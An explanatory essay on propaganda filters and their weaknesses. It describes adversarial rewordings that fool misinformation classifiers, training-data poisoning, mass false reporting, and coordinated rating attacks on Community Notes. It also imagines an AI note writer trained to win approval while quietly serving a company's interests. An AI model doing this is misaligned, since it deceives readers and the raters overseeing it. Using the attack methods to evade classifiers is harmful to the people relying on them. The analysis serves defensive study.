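A website that wants a better reliability score can change whatever the raters measure. Four of NewsGuard's published criteria, worth 25 points in all, require only disclosures, such as who owns the site. A propaganda site could meet all four in an afternoon, even with invented names if the analysts didn't check them.

NewsGuard has said that many sites improved their practices after its analysts contacted them, for example by naming their owners or adding a corrections policy. It considers this a success, and often it is. Readers learn something when a site reveals who pays for it, even if the site did so only to raise its score. But adding a corrections page that nobody ever updates can raise the score without making the site more reliable. Hardt and colleagues imagine a similar problem at a school that admits children by the number of books at home, where parents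 buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

Forethought notes that automated scores of individual speakers' reliability could reward them for saying only boring things or for deleting statements that have aged badly. It suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes things. Speakers would try to game those measures too, but gaming several at once is harder, particularly if they conflict.

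### The long fight over ad blockers

Ad blocking is the closest thing to a large real-world test of browser-side filters against well-funded opponents. In August 2016, Facebook changed its desktop site so that ad blockers could no longer distinguish advertisements from posts. Within two days, volunteers had found a way to block the ads again, and Facebook soon responded with another change. It later broke up the word "Sponsored" in the page's code with characters hidden from readers, so that blockers couldn't search for it.

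Ad blockers have kept working despite years of attempts to evade them, partly because volunteers maintain shared lists of what to block, so one person's fix reaches millions of users within hours. Propaganda filters could share lists of domains and accounts in the same way, which would work well against a network like CopyCop.

In other ways, propaganda is harder to filter than advertising. Propagandists don't have to label their posts, whereas many countries require advertisers to label advertisements, so a blocker can always find a label even if the platform disguises it in the code. People also generally agree on what an advertisement is and notice when one gets through, so they report it, but they can't report propaganda they don't recognize.

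Ad blockers also depend on whoever controls the browser. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, has restricted what extensions can do in Chrome, and some of the most powerful blockers no longer work fully there. A propaganda filter could face similar restrictions if a large platform or browser maker disliked it.

### What makes a filter harder to beat

Hardt and colleagues call keeping a filter's rules secret "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the classifier's decisions. *CAMOUFLAGE* confirmed this for fact-checking systems, including two commercial ones, by finding rewordings that fooled them using only their yes-or-no answers. Secrecy also prevents honest writers from finding out why a filter hid their posts. Forethought suggests occasionally varying how AI systems are tested. Doing the same with a filter would let its operators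 publish the general rules while making any one version less useful to study.

Limiting the number of tries helps more. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) allowed only 50 attempts per text, because estimates of how many times a day platforms let one person post range from 10 to 100. Against a BERT classifier, their most aggressive method flipped 56% of decisions on propaganda sentences but often changed the meaning, while a more careful one flipped 39%. On whole news articles, which need more edits, the best method flipped 30%, and two older methods that do well with unlimited tries failed every time. The tests also made the attack easier by giving the attacker an exact score after each attempt, instead of just showing whether the post had got through.

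A filter that runs in the browser on the user's own device can't limit how many versions of a post a propagandist tests, because the propagandist can install it too and test thousands without posting any of them. Vigil's pattern-matching mode is weaker still, since its list of phrases has to be in the extension, where a propagandist can read it. The settings that best protect a reader's privacy are therefore the easiest to test posts against. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to run millions of small tests on live audiences and quickly spread the versions that work. A limit on each account may therefore not be enough for platforms either when an attacker has thousands of accounts.

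Having many different filters gives some protection. In the invented example, being seen by everyone is worth 6 to the propagandist and rewriting the post subtracts 4. If ten different filters each covered a tenth of the readers, getting past one would be worth only 0.6, so a separate rewrite for each would not be worthwhile. Bouncer comes close to this, because every user types a different description of what to hide. The protection disappears if one rewrite gets past all ten filters, which could easily happen if developers train them on the same few hundred news articles or build them on the same language model. Propagandists also have little reason to adapt to a filter that hardly anyone uses, such as Apollolytics, which has 10 Firefox users.

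The most durable protection is to rely on signals that are hard to fake. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compared a bot detector that reads posts with one that looks at an account's past behaviour. When the researchers rewrote the bots' posts to match the surface features of human ones, the first detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The second stayed at 0.981, as it had to, because it ignores the text and nobody tried to fake the histories. Still, building a convincing history takes months, or money to buy an old account, while rewording a post takes seconds. Patterns in how an argument unfolds may also survive rewording. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) found that using them improved a classifier's accuracy by 11 percentage points on comments that a language model had rewritten repeatedly.

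Some signals are hard to remove because the message depends on them. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose post links to malware and is pointless without the link. A campaign that exists to send readers to a fake newspaper has the same problem. Coordination is also hard to hide without weakening the campaign. In the Telegram experiment, the campaigns that were hardest to detect had each channel post only one vague claim a day. Schroeder and colleagues accept that detection and evasion methods will keep changing in response to each other, and they think the realistic aim is to make attacks harder and discovery more likely.

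### Is calmer propaganda an improvement?

A filter that can't stop a propagandist from posting might still force them to use milder language. Whether that helps depends on what is wrong with propaganda.

If the problem with propaganda is deception, a filter that leads propagandists to drop an alarmist tone could make it worse. The tobacco campaigns deceived people in a sober tone. Readers, like classifiers, may treat alarmism as a warning sign, and they would lose that warning. The rewritten posts would also appear without a flag, which could make them look more trustworthy.

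If the aim is to reduce hostility, getting propagandists to use milder language is probably worthwhile. Moving hostile posts down the feed made people slightly warmer towards the other party, and "State legislators approved a water supply deal" is less likely to set neighbours against each other than calling the legislators "traitors". It is also easier for a reader to check whether legislators approved a deal than whether they are traitors.

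Calmer wording may also make the post less useful to the propagandist. The example assumed that being seen is worth 6 whatever the post says. If people share the Ohio cartoon mainly because it makes them angry, a polite version might be worth only 3. Since the rewrite costs 4, the contractor would do better to give up. This doesn't deter a campaign that never needed anger, because its posts pass the filter without a rewrite.

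## Can the flagging be turned against legitimate speakers?

Users who lie can turn a filter against legitimate speakers if it learns from their reports or ratings. X's Community Notes shows a correction only when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. This rule makes it hard to attach a false correction to someone's post, but it does much less to stop a small group from blocking a true one.

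### False reports and poisoned feedback

The simplest attack is mass false reporting. If a platform automatically hides a post after a certain number of complaints, a group can silence a legitimate speaker by complaining together. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and critics of the government. Some members impersonated their targets, then reported the real accounts as fakes.

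Attackers can also corrupt the examples that a classifier learns from. Google reported in 2018 that spammers had tried at least four times within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Propagandists could do the same to a filter that learns from user feedback, by marking their own posts as "wrongly flagged" and their opponents' posts as "propaganda".

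Poisoning a classifier's training data can work even if every label is correct. Suppose a contractor puts the slogan "Save our water" in 500 fake posts, and annotators label all of them propaganda. If only 50 posts by real residents in the training data use the slogan, 91% of the training posts containing it are propaganda. A classifier trained on this data will then give residents' posts higher propaganda scores for using their own slogan.

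Imitation also works against detectors that look for coordination. Thirty fake accounts could repost the real mother's cartoon within a minute, which would make her look like part of their network. Something similar seems to have happened in Alabama's 2017 Senate race. The New York Times obtained an internal report in which people who wanted the Democrat to win described a "false flag" operation to make it look as if Russian bots were promoting the Republican, Roy Moore. One of those involved said he didn't recall that part. The trick was meant to fool the press and voters, but it would also work on a filter that penalised accounts for having suspicious followers.

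Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could corrupt the shared feedback from AI shields by approving their own propaganda and falsely reporting opponents. They also expect people to discredit real users by calling them bots. Nobody has yet built the shields, so the warning about shared feedback is a forecast, but the Vietnamese network did much the same thing by hand.

### How Community Notes scores a note

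On X's Community Notes, volunteers called contributors write short notes that add context to posts, and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A bridging algorithm, which gives higher scores to notes approved by people who usually disagree, then determines which notes everyone sees. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have all launched similar systems based on X's algorithm (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Community Notes*).

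The algorithm tries to predict every rating. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is a constant for how favourably people rate notes in general.
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note term, which serves as the note's helpfulness score.
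- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis that the algorithm learns from past ratings.

The algorithm places people near each other on an axis if they tend to rate the same notes in the same way. It has no labels for who is on the left or the right, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the axis closely matches political leanings. If a rater and a note are on the same side of the axis, the product of their positions is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. Shared politics can therefore explain approval from one camp but not from both, so approval from both raises the note term.

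Under the basic rule in the code that X published in June 2025, a note appears if its note term is above 0.4 and its position is between −0.5 and 0.5. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system for X's owner, SpaceXAI. A separate check holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one side.

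In an invented example, μ is 0.2 and all raters are equally generous. Eight raters have a position of +1 and two have −1.

| | Larger camp (+1) | Smaller camp (−1) | Overall approval | Note term | Note's position | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 approve | 0 of 2 approve | 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| Note B | 6 of 8 approve | 2 of 2 approve | 80% | 0.68 | −0.13 | Yes |
| Note C | 8 of 8 approve | Nobody rates it | 100% | About 0.13 | About 0.66 | No |

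For notes A and B, the note term is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.2. Both notes have the same overall approval, and a majority vote would have published both, but only B has support in both camps.

Note C is harder to judge, because its ratings fit equally well whether the note is excellent or merely partisan. The algorithm settles this with a penalty on large values, which is five times heavier for note terms than for positions, so it attributes most of the approval to politics. (The figures for A and B leave out the penalty, which would lower their note terms a little.)

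### Blocking a note is easier than planting one

The two camps count equally in this example, so one rating from the smaller camp moves the note term four times as far as one from the larger camp. Three hostile accounts with a position of −1 could exploit this by rating Note B unhelpful. Its note term would fall to about 0.38 and X wouldn't show it.

Attackers would need at least thirteen accounts, for example eight in the larger camp and five in the smaller one, to plant a false note that no honest rater supports. They would also have to build rating histories that placed their accounts in opposite camps. The rule therefore protects the real Ohio mother from a false note better than it protects readers from the contractor, because the contractor's friends only have to block a true note.

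Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When 20% of the raters marked down every good note from one side, the algorithm published none of those notes, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their politics, as few as 5% of raters could block 90% of the targeted notes.

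X's algorithm ignores people whose ratings match its final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, this check caught bad raters while they were rare. But once about 12% of raters were marking down good notes from every side, they changed the final decisions, so their ratings no longer looked wrong.

These raters were invented, and a fifth of Community Notes' contributors would be more than 200,000 people. But attackers who concentrated on one note would need far fewer. The human-written notes that Li and Bakker studied had a median of 51 ratings, and if 13 hostile ratings were added to a note with 51, they would make up a fifth of the new total.

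Real groups have tried this. For CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), journalists at Columbia University's Tow Center examined Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. Its X account had claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine, and X was showing a note that refuted the claim. The channel asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its "helpful" status and disappeared from public view. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the subscribers caused the change but doesn't prove it, since notes also lose their status through ordinary disagreement.

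There is less evidence on planting. The simulated attackers marked good notes down but never tried to push bad ones up. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That is reassuring, but vaccine claims are easier to check than claims that someone secretly works for a foreign government.

Agreement between two camps also doesn't protect people whom both camps dislike. If left and right both distrusted a small religious group, a hostile note about one of its members could win approval from both. Truong and colleagues point out that people are also biased about race, age and other things that a single axis can't capture. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, defend the single axis by noting that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US Congressional votes. But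 a small, unpopular minority would hardly affect those votes, so the figure is weak evidence that one axis is enough to protect it.

### Few notes, and often late

A strict rule also stops many good notes. According to figures that Truong and colleagues cite, X showed only 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Meta reported publishing about 6% of notes on its version.

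Delays are still long. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street of data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that notes that received a verdict waited an average of 21 to 22 hours for it, compared with the earlier average of 26 hours. The median wait was much shorter, at about six hours, because some notes waited for days and raised the average.

According to Miller and colleagues, Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared. Miller and colleagues also cite an estimate that notes reduce a post's spread by 62%. The benefit depends on when the note arrives. If a post has already received 70% of the reposts it would get without a note, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by only about 14%. For an honest writer, a wrong note that halved the reposts would be a serious penalty.

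Contributors also tend to target their political opponents, according to researchers cited by Fortune (2025), who warned that the system works best on topics with broad consensus. R Street found that X showed 5.7% of human-written notes on politics, compared with 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment. A rule that requires agreement will often produce no verdict on the posts a propaganda filter is meant to catch. Contributors might agree that "Ohio Mom of 3" posts from another continent, but they are unlikely to agree on whether calling people "traitors" is propaganda.

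### When AI writes the notes

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting AI write notes while only humans rated them. X accepted the first AI writer that September. A year later, the number of notes X showed each day had risen by 86%.

AI now writes many of the notes that people see on X. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own AI writer wrote 52% of the notes that X showed. Human-written notes were also concentrated among a few people. Indicator had earlier reported that the top 1% of writers wrote almost a third of helpful notes in 2024.

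AI-written notes are often good. R Street found that X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the advantage was much smaller among those on the right.

Even so, X showed only 13% of the AI notes in that test and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap partly to timing. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so people usually wrote their notes first and collected more ratings. R Street's comparison covers all notes on all posts, including many careless human ones, which probably explains why AI does so much better in it.

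AI note writers can target innocent speakers by adding notes to posts that don't need them. Human raters gave this reason in half of their "not helpful" ratings on AI notes. In some of the rejected notes, the AI had fact-checked a joke. The raters caught those cases, but they had to spend time on them.

X's entry test for AI writers looks at their latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse, and a classifier predicts whether people will find the notes helpful. After that, X sets each writer's daily quota according to its record:

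hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

A writer with a hit rate of 10% may write 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may write the maximum of 500. This limit is a sensible defence against spam, but the hit rate measures approval rather than honesty. A company could train a writer to produce notes that both camps like and that serve the company. Under the Ohio cartoon, such a writer might propose "The data centre will use less water than a golf course", with a link to the press release. The note would be calm, sourced and possibly true, but it would leave out that the county has very little water.

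Raters might well approve it, since they tend to reward neutral language and good sources. R Street warns that a few high-volume operators, most of them anonymous, could game the system or give it a consistent slant. The bridging algorithm should catch a slant towards the left or right, but it could miss one that favours a company that uses a lot of water, because that slant might not divide raters between left and right.

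AI writing also gives hostile raters more to influence. X trains one of its writing models on notes that people previously found helpful, so a group that rates dishonestly could affect future notes as well as current ones. X's AI writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad, which saves volunteers' time. It usually waits for at least five ratings but can act on three or four if its prediction is confident enough. The prediction takes account of the raters' viewpoints, but a few quick hostile raters may still be able to remove a good note before most people have seen it.

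Attackers could also use AI note writers against an opponent. X chooses which posts to offer these writers partly from users' requests for a note and from replies such as "@grok is this true?", so a group could flood the real mother's cartoon with requests. This is a much weaker attack than mass reporting on a platform that hides posts automatically, because the AI can decline to write a note and people still rate any note it writes. X also scores each requester on the outcomes of their earlier requests.

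### Rating the raters

The same idea can protect an ordinary reporting system. Suppose 200 hostile accounts report the real mother's post, and moderators have upheld only 4% of those accounts' past reports. If the platform weights each report by the share of the reporter's past reports that moderators upheld, the 200 reports count for 8, the same as reports from ten people with an 80% record. If the platform only counted reports, the hostile group would have twenty times the weight of those ten people.

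Community Notes already has a basic form of this. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) reports that people need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record to join. A new contributor's ratings don't count until that person has made ten, according to a 2024 copy of X's Community Notes documentation. Meta's *Community Notes* page lists the same minimum. Ten ratings won't delay a determined attacker for long. Goyal and colleagues note that the algorithm places new raters near the middle of the axis, where their ratings affect the note term most directly, which gives new accounts an advantage.

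Goyal and colleagues propose giving each rater a score for how well their ratings track quality after accounting for politics. The algorithm multiplies the note term by this score when it predicts that person's ratings, so people who rate at random or purely by party have less influence. They tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. The modified algorithm reached the same accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings, which could shorten delays.

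Goyal and colleagues then added simulated attacks, in which 100 groups of 10 to 80 people marked down good notes from the other side. The new method reduced the damage by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the groups. They measured damage as the squared change in a note's score, so even in the best case, scores moved only about 22% less. The protection was limited partly because the attackers were established raters with good records. An operator can behave well for months and then use that reputation to attack one important note, so they suggest giving more weight to recent behaviour.

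### Choosing who rates, and who reviews

Random selection deals with organised groups more directly. About 1.4 million people had enrolled in Community Notes by March 2026. If 2,000 of them followed a hostile Telegram channel and could choose what to rate, they could all rate the same note. If X instead picked 50 contributors at random to rate each note, the chance that even one of them followed the channel would be only about 7%.

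Random selection would also stop people from rating mostly their own side's notes or mostly their opponents', a habit that made the simulated system easier to attack. But volunteers often ignore requests to rate notes, and ratings are already scarce, with more than half of the notes still waiting for a verdict having fewer than ten. A platform could limit random selection to notes that attract a sudden burst of ratings, so ordinary notes wouldn't have to wait.

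Limits on how many reports or notes an account can submit are easy to apply and don't require anyone to judge the content, but like limits on posting, they do little against many coordinated accounts. The account age and phone requirements help because they make each extra account harder to set up, though they also exclude newcomers and people who can't safely give a phone number.

If an attack succeeds, the victim needs a way to challenge the flag. On X, the author of a post can ask for additional review of a note on it, which brings in more raters. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to tell people promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. Without a notice, the real Ohio mother might never find out that a filter had moved her post down, and so could not appeal.

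Human reviewers can spot things that a score misses, such as 200 complaints arriving ten minutes after a Telegram post called for them, but they are slow. Bluesky's human labels for rudeness took a median of more than eight days, which is too long for a post about next week's vote. A platform can reduce the harm by leaving a heavily reported post visible until somebody has checked it, unless other evidence, such as signs of automation, supports the complaints. This would also keep real propaganda up longer.

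Isabel Holmes of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, told CJR that X should rely on a narrower group of vetted contributors and that moderation should be paid work. A small professional group is harder to infiltrate than a crowd of volunteers, but whoever picks its members gains a good deal of influence over the results.

X releases its code and its ratings, which lets outsiders look for manipulation. The Tow Center could therefore trace what happened to the Kennedy note, and Goyal and colleagues could test attacks on real data. Lloyd and colleagues found that Meta, TikTok and YouTube release neither, so outsiders would have no ratings to check if a Telegram channel organised the same campaign against a note on Facebook. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) explains that the company has also moved away from X's method and now combines separate measures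 of "helpfulness" and "consensus".

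## Who decides what gets flagged?

Several people and organisations usually share the decision. A user who types "political propaganda" into Bouncer chooses the phrase, but Imbue chose the default model and Google trained it. Because of that training, Google has more influence than the user or Imbue over which posts match. A vague instruction leaves more of the decision to the model's developer than a specific one does.

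| Decider | Who can correct a mistake | What distorts the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Its own reviewers, if the author finds out and appeals | Advertising revenue and pressure from governments |
| State | Courts, if they are independent | Officials benefit when critics fall silent |
| Private rater | Its editors, if a publisher complains | Clients and donors have interests of their own |
| Labeller chosen by the user | Its operator; readers can also unsubscribe | Loyalty to the community it serves |
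| The user's own instructions | The user, by checking the hidden posts | People seldom want to lose posts they agree with |
| Developer of the model | The developer, by retraining it; users can only switch models | Commercial interests, home-country politics and the staff's own values |

The person harmed by a mistake often can't correct it. If a reader's own filter hides the real Ohio mother's cartoon, the reader could restore it but has no reason to look, and the mother doesn't know it was hidden. She loses only one reader, but a platform or a state that makes the same mistake can take away her whole audience.

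### PropOrNot's list

In November 2016 an anonymous group called PropOrNot published a list of more than 200 websites that it said had "wittingly or unwittingly published or echoed Russian propaganda", in the words of a Washington Post editor's note reprinted by Washingtonian. PropOrNot claimed that a Russian campaign had deceived millions of Americans that year. It also released an early browser-side propaganda filter, a plug-in that highlighted the listed sites.

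The Post reported the group's findings on 24 November. The Intercept (2016) found that the group's list included WikiLeaks, the conservative Drudge Report, left-wing sites such as Truthout and Naked Capitalism, and the libertarian Antiwar.com. PropOrNot also named "allies" on its website, but Fortune (2016) reported that several of them, including Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat, said publicly that they had never heard of PropOrNot. Critics complained that some sites were listed for a single story that seemed to match Russian interests, according to iMediaEthics' *Russian propaganda & fake election news story gets editor's note*.

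PropOrNot replied that its criteria described how a site behaved, not why, so a site could qualify without any link to Russia. It removed some sites but kept its members' names secret, saying they feared Russian hackers. The Post added its editor's note about two weeks after the story, saying it did not vouch for the findings about any individual outlet. CJR criticised the note as an attempt to defend the story and back away from it at the same time.

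The group's defence shows that counting "echoes" can't separate influence from agreement. A libertarian site that opposes every American military intervention will often agree with Russian state media, and would do so even if Russia had no propaganda. Readers who installed the plug-in saw only a warning about Russian propaganda beside a site they might have trusted, and they couldn't check the qualifications or interests of the people who issued it.

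### Hamilton 68

Hamilton 68, a public dashboard, ended in a bitter dispute even though it had named backers and a published method. Researchers working with the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project set up to counter Russian disinformation, launched it in August 2017. It showed in near real time what 600 Twitter accounts were posting about. Reuters (2017) reported that analysts had identified the accounts as users who spread Russian propaganda.

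The Alliance for Securing Democracy was more careful in its original methodology, where it wrote that the accounts had a "clear connection to Russian influence" but that Russia did not directly control all of them. The accounts came from three networks, one of them derived from openly pro-Russian users. The Alliance meant to follow the network as a whole, not individual users, and it kept the list of accounts secret.

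Journalists cited the dashboard as evidence that Russians were pushing particular hashtags, including one about the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Twitter's staff identified the accounts on the dashboard's list and looked them up. They concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", according to internal messages that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in January 2023 as part of The Twitter Files. Yoel Roth, a Twitter executive, recommended an ultimatum: "you release the list or we do". Colleagues worried about taking on a politically connected organisation, and Twitter didn't publish the list.

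Taibbi called the project "one of the great media frauds of all time" in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*. The Washington Times (2023) reported the response from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which said that its methodology "never claimed this network represented 'Russian bots'" and that its experts had given interviews to explain what the tool did and didn't do. In a fact sheet, the Alliance said that the reporting ignored its published method and Twitter's own data. By then the dashboard had been closed for four years. Its successor tracks official and state-backed accounts, which are much easier to verify. Taibbi notes in Racket News' *Hamilton 68* that the new dashboard carries a red warning against treating everything on the page as connected to state propaganda.

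The Alliance is right that the caveats were there from the start, but a list that is good enough for one use can be bad for another. If half of the 600 accounts belonged to Russian operations, a sudden surge in one hashtag across the list might still be a useful clue. But a filter that hid every account on the list would silence 300 people who had done nothing wrong, and they couldn't object because the list was secret.

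### When a government decides

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about its armed forces. Eleven days later Alexei Gorinov, a councillor in a Moscow district, told a council meeting that it was wrong to plan a children's drawing contest while children were dying in Ukraine. He called the invasion a war, while officials insisted on the term "special military operation". That July a court sentenced him to seven years in prison, which an appeal court later reduced by one month.

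Software could easily enforce a rule like this with little more than a list of forbidden words. Its measured precision might be excellent, because the government that wrote the rule would also decide which flags were correct. The usual accuracy scores can't reveal this kind of failure because they measure how well a filter matches its decider's judgments, whatever those are.

### Meta's change of policy

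For years Meta paid independent fact-checking organisations to review posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it moved the posts they rated false lower in users' feeds. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that it would end the arrangement in the United States, saying that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. That April, Meta replaced them there with notes that users write and rate, modelled on X's Community Notes. Unlike the fact-checkers' ratings, these notes don't cause Meta to move a post down.

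Meta says that its American programme now has more than 1.4 million contributors and has produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people saw one in July 2026. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is about one published note for every 28 contributors. It is also only about 100 notes a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

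Community Notes mostly miss the claims that professional fact-checkers choose to check. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day as the old American programme did, and that its system needs time to mature. Meta could be labelling more posts and still missing most of those AFP checked, because users may be adding notes to less important posts. AFP's choices are a reasonable guide to which false claims matter, though they aren't a neutral sample.

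Meta's fact-checkers are still working outside the United States, though perhaps not for long. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The public can't see the notes yet, and fact-checking continues during the test (Loupia, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, 2026). But Meta has suggested that the fact-checking partnership there could end (Bell, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, 2026). Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its content decisions, urged it to keep both systems and warned that notes alone could lead to real-world harm (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Meta doesn't have to follow the board's advice on policy.

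One executive, Zuckerberg, was able to replace the people who decided what got flagged for a whole country by making an announcement. He presented the decision as a return to free expression, while Mantzarlis calls it a "sop to the Trump administration". Users had no vote on it and could not keep the old system.

### Do the models lean to one side?

Language models have political leanings, but they differ even more in how strict they are. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie at Ghent University had four models rate the articles on 1,394 politicians from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, which xAI's model Grok writes. Each model rated every article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favour", and the paper reports how often each model chose the neutral middle.

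| Model | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 15% |
| Grok-4 | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90% | 84% |

All four models rated Wikipedia more neutral than Grokipedia, including Grok, whose developer also makes Grokipedia. Their ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time. But a filter that flagged every article its model rated as biased would flag 75% of the articles with Claude and 13% with DeepSeek. Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgments, so it isn't clear which model is more accurate. Newer versions may also behave differently, so a filter's standards could change suddenly when the developer updates the model.

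Comparisons between two groups seem to depend less on the choice of model than verdicts on single items do. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeated its analysis of slant in American television news with several models that other researchers had placed at different points on the political spectrum. The difference between left-leaning and right-leaning stations appeared with every model. That is reassuring, but the test would not detect a bias that all the models share.

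A model assigned to judge a message may also judge the speaker. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two dull policy proposals, one for a shared customs platform and one for reporting cyber attacks, from 0 to 100. Only the name of the supporting government changed between versions.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
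| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, when it also had to give a reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Some suspicion may be justified, since it matters who runs a system that holds other countries' security data, but nobody asked the models to consider this. The last row shows that asking for a reason changed the verdict, which is a problem for filters that explain their flags. The experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and government, and it tested policies rather than posts.

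Part of a model's leaning comes from its developer. Models first learn from a vast collection of text, and developers then train them further to behave as the company wants. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared models from seven companies before and after this second stage. For six of the seven companies, the later training shifted the model towards the developer's country or region. The language of the question also mattered. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the researchers wrote to it in French.

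Models' political bias on domestic issues can vary by topic. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models misjudged the political leaning of a text, all of them erred to the right on elections, nearly all erred to the left on race, and none had a clear tilt on abortion. A single "left" or "right" score for a model could therefore hide errors that cancel out.

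A news outlet's name can also influence a model more than the article's content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 news events. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles. Telling the models not to be biased hardly helped and sometimes strengthened the preference. Most of these models were small by 2026 standards. A filter that only needs to judge wording can avoid the problem by removing the author's name before the model reads the post.

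People aren't a neutral benchmark either. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to judge comments containing bad arguments. Participants were much more forgiving when comments were labelled as human-written, while three language models gave nearly the same ratings whatever the label. The researchers deliberately chose uncontroversial topics, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would treat a comment labelled "Republican" or "Democrat".

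The largest set of real verdicts comes from X, where users can ask the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed 1.67 million such requests from 2025. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. This alone doesn't prove bias, because professional fact-checkers and mixed crowds of ordinary people have found the same thing, and the posts themselves may differ. The bots' disagreement with each other is a bigger problem for anyone planning to rely on just one. They agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other false. Human fact-checkers did not do much better, agreeing with one another on 64% of a small sample.

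### Should readers choose for themselves?

One argument for letting readers choose is that scholars don't agree on what propaganda is and models differ widely in what they flag, so any single standard imposes one side's answer on everyone. A reader who chooses badly mainly affects their own feed and can change the setting later. Reader choice also leaves no central control for a government or an angry advertiser to take over. People seem to like having the choice, as did study participants who could filter toxic political content on a fictional platform.

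The objection is that readers will use the filter on their opponents and leave their own side's propaganda alone, because they won't ask it to hide slant they can't see. There is decent evidence that people are worse at recognizing slant they agree with. Annotators of early propaganda datasets were reluctant to call articles they agreed with propaganda. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found that both liberals and conservatives were worse at detecting biased wording in statements that matched their politics, and that highlighting the wording didn't remove the effect.

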